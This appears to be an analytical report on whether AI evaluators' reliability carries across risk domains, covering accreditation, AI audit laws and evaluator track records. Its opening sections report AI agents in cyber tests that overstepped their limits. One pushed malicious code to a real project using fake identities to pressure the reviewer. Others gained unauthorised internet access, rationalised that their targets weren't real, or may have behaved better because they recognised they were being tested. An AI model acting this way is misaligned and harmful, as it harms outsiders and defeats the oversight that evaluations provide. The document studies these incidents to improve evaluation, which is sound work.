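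In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten runs weren't independent and are a poor basis for estimating how often a model would behave like this.

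AISI made several mistakes in running the test. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had no system monitoring what they did with it. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved, even though its job includes measuring how fast they improve.

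The prompt error also affects what the test measured, which shows how hard it is to separate mistakes in running a test from flaws in measurement. A model that wrongly concludes there is no legitimate solution may stop searching for one, so its score could understate its ability.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except cyber testing, where it has some of its best-known results. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Yet AISI already had its own research, by Souly and colleagues, on whether such models misbehave. Good practice and relevant knowledge in one part of AISI's work evidently didn't reach another, so it would be rash to assume that an evaluator will carry them into a new domain.

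AISI handled the aftermath much better. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and published a report a week later that disclosed its own errors. It also began checking old tests, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Outsiders disagreed about how serious the lapse was. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on this and similar incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment reasonable practice and approved of the disclosure, but agreed that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

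I find AISI's description of itself a little generous. The institute writes that it exists to bring such behaviour to light in controlled evaluations, but this evaluation wasn't fully controlled, and a general security alert revealed the problem. Even so, AISI could have published far less to protect its reputation. The episode is a good reason to trust AISI to report its failures in any domain, and also to ask how it contains its agents.

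### When a second look changes the answer

Other evaluators' tests went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during cyber tests built by the same evaluation partner. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

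Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and found only three of these cases. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The company found the same four cases and no others as serious.

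Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the search. A search that catches only 60 per cent of incidents would still find all four 13 per cent of the time, and it is easier to design a search around cases one already knows. The episode does show the value of having someone else ask for the data, since METR's involvement exposed the omission before METR had examined the transcripts.

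In October, AISI (2026) published a fuller investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in the British incident, and Anthropic published its own. For the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These problems were most marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar ones in models from other developers.

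Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, which matches AISI's own figures. Both organisations worked from the same test, so this is not a full replication. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model look better, which makes its agreement more convincing.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. AISI had found that newer Claude models attacked less but also mentioned more often that they were in a test. The two evaluators disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

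More runs of the same scenario wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict fewer attacks. The result is reliable, but its validity is disputed. Evaluators would need a test that the newer models don't recognise, or evidence from real use. Until then, readers can't score the two organisations on this point, because the correct answer is unknown. When a model does behave badly, Järviniemi and colleagues say evaluators should treat that as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning suggests that it believed it was in a simulation.

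### Too few checked results in any two domains

No evaluator discussed here has enough checked results in two domains for anyone to estimate how its reliability carries over from one to the other. AISI comes closest. Successes in its cyber ranges are largely self-verifying, and Anthropic's analysis supports AISI's account of Mythos 5's behaviour. But that account is AISI's only well-checked result in alignment, or close to it, and it came from a failed cyber test rather than a planned alignment evaluation. Outsiders still can't assess AISI's 2024 findings in biology, the domain where people would most like to rely on its reputation.

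METR's record includes weaknesses it reported in two monitoring systems, which count as confirmed if we accept that the companies would have objected to false findings. It also includes one inference that later events made look worse. METR's judgements about automated research are mostly too recent or too loosely worded to score. The more specialised evaluators each have one main field, so they have little work in other fields to compare it with.

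A few more results wouldn't be enough. With only one checked result in a domain, nobody can tell skill from luck. The variance model also requires several evaluators with results on comparable cases, but METR and AISI have mostly answered different questions about different models.

Evaluators' published records mainly cover process, such as methods, redactions and corrections, because evaluators can produce these by themselves. Their conclusions can be checked only if other people repeat the work or later events show whether they were right, and developers hold much of the evidence that other people would need. By the time a check is possible, the developer has often released another model and the evaluator has started evaluating that one.

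The failures that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. An agent that attacks a stranger's software project leaves traces, and somebody complains. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model can't help a novice with a pathogen, there may be nothing to notice for years, or ever. The past year's record therefore contains many open internet connections and badly configured prompts but hardly any mistaken conclusions about risk. That doesn't show that evaluators are better at judging risk than at running tests.

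## How do accreditation and AI law treat an evaluator entering a new field?

An accreditation body, usually a national organisation, examines a laboratory and approves it for particular tests. A laboratory that tests drinking water can't rely on its reputation to start testing food, but it doesn't have to wait years for events to prove it right either. AI evaluators have no such system yet, although several American states have begun to write rules about who may check AI companies.

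### What a laboratory's accreditation covers

Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence. A laboratory that passes receives a scope of accreditation, a list of the specific tests the body has found it competent to do. An entry usually gives the material, the property and the method, for example lead in drinking water by mass spectrometry. The laboratory may not claim accreditation for any other test, however good its record.

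The standard requires the laboratory as a whole to be impartial, keep proper records, deal with complaints, audit itself and correct the mistakes it finds. For each test, the laboratory must also have competent staff and suitable equipment, and show that it can use the method properly. If it invented the method, or uses a standard one outside its intended purpose, it must also show that the method is valid for that test.

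Suppose the water laboratory wants to add a test for salmonella in chicken. Assessors who have already examined its record-keeping and complaints procedure don't have to review them again. But they need new evidence that it employs competent microbiologists, keeps its samples free of contamination and detects salmonella when it is there. Accreditation bodies can base their scrutiny on the risk, so they may accept documents if the extension is small and send an expert to watch the staff work if it is large.

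This is close to the earlier division of an evaluator's quality into general and domain components. The laboratory gets credit in the new field for its management, but not for its skill at measuring lead. The rule is a practical convention and doesn't show how often good water laboratories make good food laboratories. It does address whether the evaluator is good enough in absolute terms, which no cyber record could settle for biology.

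ISO/IEC 17025 also sets separate requirements for interpreting results. If a laboratory adds an opinion to its measurements, such as that the water is unsafe for infants, the opinion must come from someone authorised to give it, and the laboratory must record its basis. An AI evaluator does something similar when it concludes from a model's score on a virology quiz that the model poses "no serious biological risk". Accreditation for running the quiz would not by itself show that the evaluator was competent to draw that conclusion.

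### When a laboratory may add a test by itself

Because a fixed list of tests can become a burden when methods change quickly, accreditation bodies offer some laboratories a flexible scope, which approves a range of tests instead of naming each one. A laboratory with a flexible scope for metals in water could add cadmium after checking that its method works and recording how it checked. Assessors would review those records on a later visit. Under European rules, a flexible scope doesn't cover new principles of measurement, so the laboratory would still have to apply before adding tests that involve growing bacteria.

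AI evaluators would need something like a flexible scope, because their tests go out of date quickly. Two models defeated AISI's hardest simulated network the first time AISI used it. An evaluator that needed separate approval for each new network would probably lose months each year. A flexible scope for attacks on simulated networks would let it build the next one immediately, but would not let it run a laboratory trial with novices.

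Cases in between are harder. A virology quiz can run on almost the same software as a set of hacking puzzles, so the principle of measurement hardly changes, but judging the questions still takes a virologist. A scope that described only the method would let a cyber evaluator run the quiz without new evidence. That seems too loose, so the scope should also specify the risk domain.

The European Union already requires medical device assessors to be qualified for both the kind of device and the technologies it uses. Before a manufacturer can sell a higher-risk device, a notified body has to assess it. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations designated by a member state, and EU codes define which devices each one may assess. One set of codes describes the kind of device, so a body with the code for dental implants can't certify heart valves unless it also has the code for cardiovascular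 implants. Another set covers features and technologies found in many kinds of device, such as sterility or software. To assess a pacemaker, a body needs the code for that type of active implant as well as the codes for its sterile packaging and its software.

A notified body that wants another code has to go through the designation procedure for it, even if it has already certified other devices. The rules also cover individual product reviewers, who normally need four years of relevant professional experience, including two with the device or technology in question or its scientific aspects. An equivalent rule for AI would be based on whether the person who signed off a biology test had worked in biology, which is more informative than the age of the organisation.

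### Proficiency tests, and the data that regulators don't publish

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which they examine a case whose answer only the organiser knows. ISO/IEC 17043 requires the organisers to be competent and impartial.

Organisers often grade a measurement with a z-score, which is the laboratory's error divided by a standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable for the test. Scores between −2 and 2 are normally satisfactory, and scores above 3 or below −3 are normally failures. Suppose a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.8 has a z-score of 1.6 and passes. A laboratory that reports 11.7 has a z-score of 3.4 and has to find out what went wrong.

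Nobody can run a proficiency test for every item on a long list of tests, so European guidance lets a laboratory group related tests and count a result in one towards the others. The laboratory has to justify the grouping by showing that the techniques, properties and materials are comparable. An AI evaluator that wanted its results on office networks to count towards industrial control systems could reasonably face the same requirement. Without it, evaluators would have an incentive to make their groups as broad as possible.

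American rules for medical laboratories treat technical failure and dishonesty differently. The regulator judges proficiency by speciality and by individual test, so a laboratory that repeatedly fails in microbiology may have to stop that work but can carry on with chemistry. A laboratory that deliberately sends its proficiency samples to another laboratory to get the right answers can lose its whole certificate for at least a year. This fits the earlier argument that cheating in one field, unlike incompetence, should reduce trust in an evaluator's other work.

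Thousands of medical laboratories take proficiency tests in several specialities every year, so regulators and test organisers almost certainly hold excellent data on whether quality in one speciality carries over to another. But they usually publish a pass rate for each test, which doesn't show whether the same laboratories fail in more than one speciality. If 5 per cent of laboratories fail in chemistry and 5 per cent fail in microbiology, the share that fail both could be anything from zero to 5 per cent, and would be 0.25 per cent if the two were unrelated. An analysis that followed the same laboratories across specialities would provide an estimate of the general component for one kind of testing, and would probably cost very little.

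### Proposals for approving AI evaluators

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are licensed outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. The paper proposes that a separate oversight body approve IVOs for "defined categories of work, not universal competence". For example, approval to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically allow an IVO to assess AI systems' cyberattack abilities.

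That example is easy because hardly anybody would confuse the two. Kalkar and colleagues don't specify how narrow a category should be, and the difficult decisions are about closely related fields. Cyber and autonomy tests share so many methods that a single category might be sensible, but a "misuse" category that included both virology and network attacks would be far too broad.

Kalkar and colleagues would allow a consortium or specialist subcontractors where no single organisation has the expertise, provided that one lead organisation remains accountable. This could work well for a cyber evaluator entering biology, because specialists would supply the missing knowledge and the lead would be answerable for the test even if they got it wrong. The oversight body would still have to check that the lead took its virologists' advice into account.

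The oversight body would assess both the validity of an evaluator's methods and its competence in using them. It would check a random selection of evaluations, those with the highest stakes and those that had drawn credible complaints, and could suspend or withdraw approval after serious failures. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to take proficiency tests, with some test cases disguised as ordinary work because people may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

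According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are no criteria for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators and no institutions to do it. They suggest starting with what an oversight body can verify now, which is technical expertise, expertise in the relevant domain and documented quality management, and adding requirements as methods improve. For the first few years, approval in a domain would show that an evaluator had suitable people and procedures, but not that its results were right. Approval would still be better evidence than a track record in cybersecurity, because the evaluator's staff would at least know the new domain.

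Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar design, an accreditation programme with "tiered certifications and specialty endorsements", along with a non-profit body that would audit the auditors and could revoke accreditation. A specialty endorsement would work like an entry on a laboratory's scope of accreditation. The general certification would cover what carries over between domains, such as independence and secure handling of confidential material.

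They also recommend that auditors look at a company's safety practices as a whole, because they fear that someone who examines only one component will wrongly assume that the rest is sound. This is in some tension with endorsements, since a strictly specialised auditor is more likely to make that mistake. But an auditor who looks at the whole company can lack the expertise to judge several parts of it, so the two recommendations are compatible only if the lead auditor brings in specialists for those parts.

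The AI Evaluator Forum has called for each company to embed several specialist evaluators, so that no single evaluator has to be competent in every domain, but its September letter doesn't set up a way to find out who has the necessary expertise. The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as one example of terms that make an evaluation credible. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which used it for a mental health evaluation. Organisations with such different specialities can share the standard because its terms concern independence and transparency rather than any particular subject. Following it improves an evaluator's process record in every domain, but isn't evidence of expertise in a particular one, such as virology.

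Governments have also started to write guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that wants internationally recognised ways to measure AI. An accreditation body could one day assess evaluators against guidance like this, but publishing the guidance does not show which evaluators follow it.

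### What the laws require

Few of the laws and voluntary codes about AI evaluators tie approval to a risk domain. The table shows the position in early December 2026 and is based on the legal texts and an overview by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status and dates | Is approval tied to a risk domain? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; approval criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No, but applicants must list their methods |
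| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | No, and no public body approves auditors |
| Connecticut pilot | Passed May 2026; runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Partly, since applicants name the risks they will check |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025; not passed | Partly, since applicants would choose the risks |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026; not passed | Apparently not; it covers catastrophic risk as a whole |
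| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Evaluators should know the specific risk, but nobody approves them |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Not in the announced terms |

Under California's law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with "sufficient technical expertise" and is independent of the companies it assesses. None of these criteria mentions a particular risk. An applicant must also submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so the agency could limit a designation to those.

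Unless the agency does so, an IVO could enter a new field very easily, because it has to report changes to its application only once a year. An organisation that won its designation with cyber benchmarks might start evaluating biology in February and tell the state the following January. An accredited laboratory that added a test in a new field could not present that test as accredited in the meantime.

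An earlier draft did name domains. As summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have made applicants explain their approach to cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and the autonomy and escape of AI models. That looks stricter than the final law, but it is not the same as approving evaluators separately for each domain. If every applicant had to cover the whole list, the requirement could have pushed specialists into fields they didn't know. SecureBio, for example, might have had to create a cybersecurity programme to qualify.

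The draft would also have required courts, in lawsuits over harm from an approved model, to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but isn't conclusive. Approving an evaluator too broadly is therefore less serious, because a court can still consider that the auditor had no experience with the risk that caused the harm.

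Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first US state AI law to require independent auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer of frontier models with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions don't require any public body to confirm the auditor's competence.

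The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Assessing these risks takes very different specialists, yet a developer can hire a single auditor with experience in only one of them.

This matters less than it might, because the audit mainly checks whether the developer published and followed a safety framework and met the related transparency rules. An auditor who knows little virology can confirm that a company ran the biology tests it promised, but might not notice that the tests were too easy. Readers could easily mistake a finding of compliance for a finding of safety. The audit report must list the people involved and describe the method, so a reader could check whether a biologist took part, but the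 public will see a redacted copy that might omit those details.

Connecticut's law comes closest to a scope of accreditation. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires an applicant to describe the harms and risks its programme covers. For each risk, the applicant must propose an acceptable level, measurable indicators with targets, and a way to test whether models meet them. An applicant that listed both cyberattack and biological misuse would have to make the case for each separately, so an excellent plan for the first would not make up for a gap in the second.

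The weakness is that applicants write their own standards. Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will have to decide whether a proposed limit on biological risk is sensible, and it must run the pilot within its available budget. The pilot can include at most five organisations, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), so it will also produce little data on how evaluators perform outside their specialities.

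Ohio's bill has a similar structure. Maisva (2026) explains in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* that an organisation would need a plan for verifying that AI models and applications limit risk. Kalkar and colleagues add that the organisation's methods would have to be rigorous enough for the risks it chose, and that the attorney general could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. The power to revoke suits AI well because an evaluator can fall behind in a field without making any obvious mistake. The bill's sponsor and the policy group Fathom spoke in favour at two committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

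The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most demanding standards for expertise. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists four risks for companies to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators for each risk, with some exceptions, and to look for people who combine technical skill with knowledge of that risk. Evidence of this expertise can include relevant research, a widely used test for the risk, or several years of work in the field.

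As an exception, a company that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but should allow for the extra uncertainty. This is a sensible way to handle a shortage, because it leaves the gap visible instead of filling it with a respected organisation from another field. But it also gives companies a reason not to search very hard. And because companies decide for themselves who is qualified, they could still interpret "relevant" loosely enough to accept a cyber specialist for a biology evaluation.

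The White House Accord's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the White House. An auditor could then measure those controls against a common standard, which would leave less to the auditor's judgement. The accord would still need a separate rule requiring whoever judges the biosecurity controls to know about biosecurity.

### Would narrow approvals protect the incumbents?

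The cost of separate approval for each domain falls most heavily on small evaluators. Suppose approval in one domain costs $150,000 and lasts three years. That adds $5,000 to the cost of each evaluation for an evaluator that does ten a year in that domain, and $25,000 for one that does two. Large organisations can also afford staff who only prepare applications.

Narrow approvals could also worsen the shortage of evaluators. If ten evaluators were each approved in two of six domains, each domain would have about three on average. If one of those were busy and another had a conflict of interest, a developer would be left with only one. The EU had a similar shortage after it tightened its rules on medical devices. There were too few notified bodies, the approved assessors, to handle all the certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The device codes were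 only one part of those rules, so they can't explain the whole shortage.

However, narrow approval can help newcomers. A team of three virologists and an engineer could plausibly show that it can test for biological misuse, but not that it can also test for cyberattack, persuasion and loss of control. A single licence for everything would exclude that team and favour the few organisations large enough to cover every field. Kalkar and colleagues accordingly advise organisations that want to become IVOs to build credibility by specialising.

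Public policy can lower the remaining costs. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a compulsory fund, part of which would support proficiency tests, training and shared methods on equal terms. An independent committee would assign work to qualified evaluators in rotation, so that it didn't automatically go to incumbents. Small evaluators would face lighter requirements, such as written protocols and declarations of interest instead of a compliance department. Some of the proposal's contributors work for evaluation organisations and might benefit from such a fund, though this is true of almost everyone with the expertise to design one.

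The objection to domain-specific approval is strongest when approval depends on experience, as it did in American regulation of credit rating agencies. Since 2007 the agencies have registered separately for five classes of borrower or security, including asset-backed securities, the class that covers mortgage deals. Under the original rules, a newcomer had to submit statements from ten large investors who had used its ratings for at least three years. Agencies that already had official recognition were exempt, and the three biggest registered in all five classes within months. Despite its separate categories, the system did not test any agency's ability to rate a mortgage security. Domain approval for AI evaluators would be fairer and more useful if it required all applicants, established or new, to give correct answers on unfamiliar cases, which a good team can do in its first year.

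## When is a first result in a new domain good enough to act on?

Developers and governments already receive reports from evaluators working in a domain for the first time, and they have to decide what to do with these reports before an accreditation system exists. How much they need to trust a report depends on what they would do without it and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Why a precaution needs less trust than a release

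Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous in some domain. If it is, an ordinary release would cause $1 billion of harm. Extra safeguards would cost $10 million and prevent half the harm, while holding the model back would cost $60 million and prevent all of it.

An evaluator new to the domain tests the model. This evaluator would detect 60 per cent of dangerous models and raise a false alarm about 20 per cent of harmless ones. An evaluator with a proven record in the domain would detect 95 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms. The table shows the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars. All figures are invented.

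| Evidence | Chance of danger | Ordinary release | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 5% | 50 | **35** | 60 |
| Newcomer reports danger | 13.6% | 136 | 78 | **60** |
| Newcomer reports no danger | 2.6% | 26 | **23** | 60 |
| Proven evaluator reports no danger | 0.3% | **3** | 12 | 60 |

Without a test, the best option is to release the model with safeguards. If the newcomer reports a danger, holding the model back becomes the better option. If the newcomer reports no danger, releasing with safeguards is still best, so the result doesn't change the decision. The same result from the proven evaluator would justify an ordinary release.

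If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm, an evaluator would have to detect at least 69 per cent of dangerous models for its all-clear to justify an ordinary release. If the harm were $5 billion, it would have to detect 94 per cent. A good cyber record might persuade someone that an evaluator new to the domain detects 65 per cent rather than 60, but that is below both thresholds.

Acting on an alarm also requires some trust in the evaluator. If the newcomer raised false alarms about more than 28 per cent of harmless models, its warning would not justify holding this model back. But other experts can often check a reported danger before anyone spends $60 million.

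An imperfect test can be worth having when the alternative is no outside test. The newcomer's test reduces the expected cost from $35 million to $31 million, so it is worth up to $4 million. The proven evaluator's test would reduce the expected cost to about $17 million.

These sums include harm to everyone. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would choose an ordinary release even without a test, so it would accept a far less reliable all-clear from an evaluator than the public should.

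### What can stand in for a track record

One inexpensive check is to have an evaluator that is new to the domain repeat a published study and see whether it gets a similar answer. Developers can make this easier by releasing their tools. Anthropic, for example, released a replication of the AI agents it built to audit models for misalignment, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. A successful repeat shows that the evaluator can carry out an established method, but not that the method measures the right thing or that the evaluator could design a new one. The evaluator also knows which answer to aim for, so it should decide how to analyze the data before it sees any.

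Tests on deliberately altered models are more informative. Someone trains a model to have a known ability or habit, mixes it with unaltered models, and asks the evaluator to find it. Anthropic tested its auditing agents this way. VentureBeat reports that one of them, which builds behavioural tests, can distinguish models with implanted behaviours from those without. The same method would work for human evaluators.

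Altered models can also test elicitation. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people can train models to hide particular abilities or to aim for particular scores. An evaluator that gets such a model to reveal what it can do has shown skill at elicitation.

Altered models are useful mainly because they provide an estimate of the detection rate, which the decision above depends on. To be 95 per cent confident that an evaluator detects at least 69 per cent of dangerous models, an organiser would need it to find nine altered models out of nine. For a detection rate of at least 94 per cent, it would have to find 49 out of 49. The test also needs unaltered models, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by calling every model dangerous.

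The weakness is that an implanted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. In biology, implanting an ability to help people with pathogens would also be reckless, so the organiser would have to implant a harmless ability that is about as hard to detect.

Blind duplicates can be used even when nobody knows the right answer. The organiser gives the evaluator the same model twice under different names, as a proficiency test might include a disguised sample. Suppose a persuasion evaluator reports that one copy moves people's views by 4 points and the other by 7, each with a margin of error of 1 point. The gap is too big for those margins to explain, so either the margins are too narrow or something in the procedure changed. If the scores match, the evaluator may still have made the same mistake twice. Duplicates are also hard to disguise from embedded evaluators,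 who can see which models a company is working on.

A second evaluator can catch mistakes that only the first would make. If two newcomers each miss 40 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same dangerous model only 16 per cent of the time. Two all-clears would then reduce the chance of danger in the example to 1.3 per cent, low enough for an ordinary release. If both evaluators always miss the same models, the chance stays at 2.6 per cent after the second all-clear. Different methods and staff therefore matter more than a good reputation when choosing a second evaluator.

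Second opinions on AI models have rarely been independent tests of the same claim. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. A joint assessment combines two teams' expertise but produces one answer, so readers can't tell whether the teams would have agreed if they had worked separately.

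OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models for alignment problems, though VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* notes that they weren't attempting a like-for-like comparison. Both companies have complained that the British and American institutes use different tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Different tests make scores hard to compare, but they also make both institutes less likely to miss the same problem. Ideally, evaluators would use their own tests to answer the same precisely worded question.

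An evaluator can also name the domain specialists who designed its test and approved its conclusions. Readers can then look up whether a virologist has worked with the relevant kind of virus. Companies often provide less detail. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) thanks 45 individual testers and six organisations in alphabetical lists that don't give their fields. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10 per cent for open-ended outside testing. The developer had mentioned testers with "deep subject matter expertise", and the review recommended that it describe their methods and expertise in detail. Naming specialists shows that the evaluator had access to their knowledge, but not that its managers listened to them.

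Finally, the evaluator can register a forecast before anyone knows the answer. It might give a 90 per cent chance that another team repeating its persuasion study will find an effect of between 4 and 8 points. Ten such forecasts would help expose serious overconfidence. An evaluator whose 90 per cent ranges contained the truth only half the time would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting nine or more right. Registered expectations are useful even when they are wrong. Hong and colleagues, for example, disclosed the success rates they had planned for in their laboratory trial, so readers could see that novices did much worse than specialists had expected.

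Forecasts work best for questions that another experiment will soon answer. They can't help with a decision due next week or with harms that nobody will observe.

### A cyber evaluator is asked to judge persuasion

Suppose a firm has an excellent record in network attack tests but has never run a persuasion test. A developer asks it whether a new model could change many voters' views before an election. The table shows how much of the firm's record the developer could reasonably rely on.

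| Part of the work | What the cyber record supports | What the firm must show anew |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the model and confidential data | Accept | How it will protect participants' personal data |
| Running the model and recording conversations | Accept | That its prompts bring out the model's full persuasive ability |
| Candour about mistakes | Mostly accept, if similar clients paid for the earlier work | A published plan, with the main analysis fixed in advance |
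| Statistics | Accept the calculations | That it can plan a large experiment with a control group |
| Recruiting and protecting participants | Nothing | Approval from an ethics board and a plan for correcting false claims |
| Checking the model's factual claims | Nothing | How often independent fact-checkers agree with its ratings |
| Judging the effect on an election | Nothing | A named specialist in political behaviour, with a written argument |

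Persuasion is a fairly good domain for a newcomer because a firm with no track record there can get useful substitutes for one within weeks. It could begin by repeating one comparison from AISI's study of political persuasion. An outside organiser could then give it two versions of a small open model, one of them trained to persuade, without saying which was which. If the trained version moved ratings by 5 points more, the firm would need about 390 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences require far more people, so this check shows only whether the firm can detect large effects.

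A survey specialist should help design the main experiment, and a second team should repeat at least part of it. If the election is too soon for that, the developer should still commission the test but treat an all-clear as provisional.

The first report should describe what the firm measured before it says anything about elections. It could read like this:

> In an experiment with 2,400 British adults, conversations with this model moved ratings of political statements by 6 points more than control conversations did (95 per cent interval 4 to 8). We did not measure votes or test a version trained to persuade. This is our first persuasion study, and our results in cybersecurity are not evidence that it is right.

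The report should also name the specialists and state who paid. If the firm finds no clear effect, it should give the largest effect consistent with its data. An interval from −2 to 2 points means that an effect of up to 2 points is still possible, which could matter in a close election. Reporting "no serious persuasion risk" would hide this and also suggest that the firm had studied how voters behave.

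The 6-point result would justify a precaution that takes little effort, such as monitoring accounts that send political messages to many people. A result close to zero wouldn't justify removing the developer's existing monitoring, because a campaign could train the model further or use it in ways the experiment didn't cover.

### Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic, which raises the same questions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

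Faculty had tested models before. It was founded in 2014 and offers AI safety among its services, according to Accenture (2026), which completed its purchase of the firm in March. Faculty also builds AI systems, including an early warning system that the National Health Service used during the Covid pandemic. It had more than 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, and had worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*.

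In September 2023 the British government's science department, DSIT, gave Faculty a £487,325 contract for AI safety research. DSIT held no competition because, according to its *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), only Faculty could supply the service "owing to technical reasons", which the department didn't explain. It then awarded the firm £298,630 to map the safeguards of selected closed models, and how attackers might get past them, for AISI's safeguards team (DSIT, 2024). That work was due to run from November 2024 to March 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI named Faculty as one of the six organisations that had red-teamed its o1 model.

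Faculty therefore has relevant experience in red-teaming and testing safeguards, two of its three tasks at Anthropic. There is much less public evidence for the third, alignment, which neither contract notice mentions. The contracts also don't show whether Faculty's findings were right. But the British government hired it a second time, presumably after seeing confidential work that outsiders can't, which is mild evidence of quality.

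There are good arguments for the engagement. Accenture has far more money and staff than the non-profit evaluators, and a billion dollars could train many people in a field that is short of them. Anthropic also expects the evaluations to draw on Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. This could help with testing safeguards, because an evaluator who knows how companies connect models to their own systems will think of more ways for things to go wrong. Faculty also had other sources of income. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* put Faculty's government contracts at £26.6 million or more.

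The main objection is about independence. In its September letter, published on the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The two companies had also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture for designing products based on Claude. A damning evaluation could make those products harder to sell.

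Accenture has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI. TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000-employee training program* describes it as a major channel for getting both companies' models into businesses. Accenture is therefore less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it still has an interest in customers believing that AI models are safe.

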